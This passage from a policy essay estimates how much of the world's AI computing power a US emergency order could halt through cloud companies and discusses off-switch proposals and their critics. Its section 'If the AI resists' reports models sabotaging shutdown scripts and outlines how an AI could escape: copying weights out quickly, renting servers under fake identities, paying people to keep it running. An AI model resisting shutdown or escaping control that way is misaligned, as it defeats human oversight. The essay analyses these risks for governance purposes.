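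The figures by country come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China made itself. The American share is rising and was 78 percent for the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

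Estimates for China differ mainly in what they include. The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or 3 percent of the world total, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 percent of the world total. An American order could cut off some of the rented computing power but almost none of the rest.

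Most other countries have very little computing power for AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites University of Oxford research which found that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than a single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic.

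A government has different powers over chips owned by its companies than over chips located on its territory. Washington can threaten Microsoft's executives with prison over a server in Sweden, but only Swedish police can enter the building and unplug it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which compares national positions in the AI industry, warns that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its facilities is enough to establish government control.

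### A worked estimate

The share of the world's AI computing power that an order would halt is a sum over groups of owners. For each group, multiply its share by the fraction of its chips that it switches off in time:

share halted = (share of group 1 × fraction obeying) + (share of group 2 × fraction obeying) + …

The five big American companies have 71 percent. China has 8 percent, made up of 5 percent held by Chinese companies and 3 percent brought in by smugglers. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had about 3 percent. According to Epoch AI, the owners of the remaining 18 percent include smaller cloud companies (such as CoreWeave and Lambda in the United States and Nebius and Nscale in Europe), projects backed by foreign governments, private companies and research laboratories. Nobody has published a reliable split by nationality, so the table assumes that half of this 18 percent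 is American.

The fractions are assumptions too. In the high-compliance case, the companies believe the warning, and most allied governments ask their own data centres to stop as well. In the low-compliance case, American companies argue over the order's scope, keep running whatever they consider essential, and get little help from abroad. Chinese owners ignore Washington in both cases.

| Owners | Share of computing power | Assumed fraction obeying, high | Assumed fraction obeying, low | Halted, high (points) | Halted, low (points) |
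|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five big US companies | 71% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 67.5 | 42.6 |
| Other American owners | 12% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Owners elsewhere, except China | 9% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Owners in China | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | about 83% | about 48% |

If these assumptions are roughly right, Washington could halt between half and five-sixths of the world's AI computing power. The result depends mostly on whether five companies comply. If their compliance drops by ten percentage points, the total falls by about seven points, while the same drop among foreign owners outside China lowers it by less than one. If Google alone refused, the upper estimate would fall to about 59 percent.

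An order of this kind would also stop much computing that nobody considers dangerous. Google and Meta, for example, use their chips partly to select advertisements and recommend videos. The five leading American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 31 percent of the world total. A President would probably try halting only these developers first, since that would mean contacting just five companies and would leave most other computing alone. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the British government would also want to be consulted.

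### What would keep running

In the high-compliance case, 17 percent of the computing power stays on, which is about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or twice what OpenAI was using at the time. In the low-compliance case, more than 10 million stay on. Both figures are for the end of 2025, and the totals have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

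Chips that are still on would be scattered among many owners, which would make it hard to train a very large model on them. Running an existing model is much easier. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model. 3.5 million H100-equivalents are equal in speed to more than 400,000 such servers.

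A halt through cloud companies could work well against a dangerous training project, which needs tens of thousands of good chips in one place for months. Its main weakness is that it works badly against a dangerous model that other people already have, because the percentage halted then matters much less than whether anyone is still running a copy.

Open-weight models, such as those from Moonshot AI and the French company Mistral, are the clearest limit on Washington's power to halt AI abroad. Washington could make the American website Hugging Face, which distributes most of them, take a model down, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026. If a closed model becomes dangerous in January, halting it may help only until about May, when a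 similar model could be available to download.

In China, Beijing would decide whether to halt AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei owns it and fills it with its own chips, so no American company could switch it off. It is small by American standards, but it has about forty times the computing power of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. If the Chinese government agreed with Washington about the danger, it could close such sites faster than any sanction could. Closing them would raise the estimate by as much as eight points and remove the largest group of chips outside American control that falls under a single government.

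The order would also not remove copies of a closed model's weights that a spy service or an employee had already stolen, and the developer might not know about the theft. The estimate also leaves out gaming cards, which can run smaller models in people's homes.

### Foreign governments and local staff

Some American-owned chips would probably stay on too. American companies own about 83 percent of the world's AI computing power under the assumptions above, but only 72 percent of the world total is in the United States. At least 11 percent of the total must therefore be American-owned but abroad, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods and dates. If the host governments kept all of those chips running, the high-compliance result would fall from 83 percent to about 72 percent.

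They have done this with other industries. In September 2022 Germany put the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under a government trustee to keep their refineries working. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Nexperia's Chinese unit then told its employees they could ignore instructions from the Dutch headquarters. The factory in China kept working, but the headquarters stopped sending it the silicon wafers it needed.

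The American parent of a data centre facing seizure could send shutdown commands and withdraw encryption keys within minutes, long before a minister could sign the seizure order. But the chips would still be there, and technicians on site could restart them with other software. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. The new operators would lose the parent's updates and probably some customers' data, as operators of some sovereign clouds eventually would, but they could have a downloaded model running within days.

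Whether a government would help stop an AI system depends on what it believes about the system's danger and Washington's motives. Berlin, for example, might gladly help if its own scientists considered the system dangerous, but it would be much less willing if it suspected that Washington wanted to protect an American company's lead.

### If the AI resists

All of this assumes that only people would hinder a shutdown. An AI system with reason to avoid being switched off could copy itself elsewhere during the hours that lawyers and officials need. Copying 500 gigabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes less than seven minutes, so about 40 such copies could have been made in the time Anthropic took to switch off its models in June. Developers can prevent some of this. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

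There is some evidence that models can do parts of this. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, found that the best models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing cloud providers' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Models have improved a lot since, so those results are a minimum for what current models can do. The research group Palisade reported the same year that some models sabotaged a script that was about to switch them off, in a few cases after researchers had told them to allow it. The setting was artificial and the models may only have been trying to finish their task, but that is still a problem for anyone relying on a model to comply with a shutdown.

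If a copy of an AI model escaped, cloud companies would have to search millions of accounts for one held under a fake identity, rather than close a known customer's account. A running model looks much like any other heavy computing job from outside, and a small host that takes cryptocurrency might not check. The copy could also pay or persuade people to keep it running. A company might have to switch off all its AI chips and restore each customer's access only after checking them.

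Officials would also want to disconnect the developer's data centres from the network before sending a letter that the AI might read, and they would need people at the power switches in case the AI controlled the software. The industry's physical concentration would help. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, few enough that a government could send someone to each American site on the same day.

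Once copies of an AI had spread abroad, the remaining options for stopping it would be bad. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined several in 2025, including a worldwide internet shutdown and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. He found that they could do great damage without reliably stopping the AI. Halting an AI through cloud companies is therefore much more valuable before it escapes than after.

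### Farrell and Newman on network hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have the best-known explanation of why Washington has this sort of power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with laws and institutions suited to exploiting it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples are the internet and Swift, the bank messaging company.

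Farrell and Newman's theory fits the cutoffs well. Washington uses American providers for surveillance through the CLOUD Act and to deny access through sanctions, and OFAC is the kind of institution they have in mind. The theory also explains why the EU could make Microsoft cut off an Indian refinery but India could not make it cut off a European one, since Microsoft had a lot to lose in Europe.

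Control of a network hub is less useful for a general halt, because AI models can run without a network. A bank cut off from Swift has trouble because a payment needs another bank to receive it, whereas a model on its user's own server needs only electricity. Washington therefore has strong leverage over people who rent computing power, but almost no effect on those who already have both the chips and the model weights.

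The chip supply is a better chokepoint, though a slow one. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, and most are American designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Washington could therefore keep most chip owners from expanding by blocking sales of new chips, but the chips they already have would take years to wear out.

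### Advocates of an off switch and their critics

Some researchers want governments to build the ability to halt AI before they need it. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, call for an "off switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They define this as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. A draft treaty that the institute published later that year would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

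This would close many of the gaps in the estimate, since inspectors would already know where the chips were. But it requires China to take part, and a government that has agreed to inspections is no longer being coerced through its cloud provider. A less ambitious proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by Lennart Heim and colleagues, would have cloud companies verify large customers and keep records of their computing. An emergency order could then stop specific training runs without cutting off hospitals, though it would not affect people who own their chips.

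Critics worry more about who would control the off switch. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, and that societies should invest in withstanding misuse instead. If they are right that AI will spread slowly and leave time to adapt, a worldwide off switch would create a larger risk than the one it prevents. But adapting afterwards would not be enough if an AI system could do irreversible harm within weeks.

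Governments' record of shutting down the internet supports the fear of abuse. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or school exams. Governments generally justified them as protecting order or security. American law would not easily stop a President from doing the same with AI. Congress can vote to end an emergency under IEEPA, but the President can veto that decision, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses.

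Better procedure could reduce the risk without making a halt much slower. In urgent national security cases, American law already lets the Attorney General start surveillance at once but requires a judge's approval within seven days. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, under which a halt would lapse after a week unless a court had reviewed the evidence. Allied governments might also want a share in the decision. They would have more reason to obey an order they had helped to make, and the order would be clearer for the companies that had to follow it.

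### Does each political use weaken the power?

Many critics of the cutoffs also make the practical argument that each time Washington uses its power over American technology for an ordinary political purpose, it gives foreign customers another reason to leave, so fewer of them will be within reach in a real emergency. Farrell and Newman also expected targets to try to escape the hubs.

Customers have left US cloud providers when they had no choice, as many in Russia did. Something similar is happening with chips in China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power after official Nvidia sales paused. But leaving is difficult. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

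So far, worldwide figures show no shift away from American companies. The five largest increased their share of AI computing power by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, a period that included the cutoffs of Karim Khan and Nayara Energy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies plan data centres years ahead and the figures end before the Anthropic order and the sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court. The figures also track who buys chips, and much of the buying is by American companies with American customers.

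Even a substantial loss of business would weaken an emergency halt only modestly. If a tenth of the five companies' share, or about 7 points, moved to foreign owners outside China, the high-compliance result would fall from 83 to about 80 percent and the low-compliance result from 48 to about 45 percent, using the same assumed fractions.

Losing the cooperation of foreign governments would reduce Washington's power to halt AI more than losing customers would. As calculated above, the high figure drops by about ten points if those governments keep American-owned data centres on their territory running, three times the effect of losing a tenth of the business. Governments could refuse to help even if no customers left. A minister who has watched Washington cut off a court in The Hague may not believe the next American warning, and would have perhaps a day to decide whether to help.

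Cutoffs also give companies useful practice. Lawyers and engineers at Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic now know how to carry out an order within hours, partly because they have had to. But they could learn this from drills, or from cutting off criminals, without giving allies a reason to doubt them. Political cutoffs add little to that readiness, and they reduce the trust Washington would need if it asked the German, British and Japanese governments to switch off their own machines.
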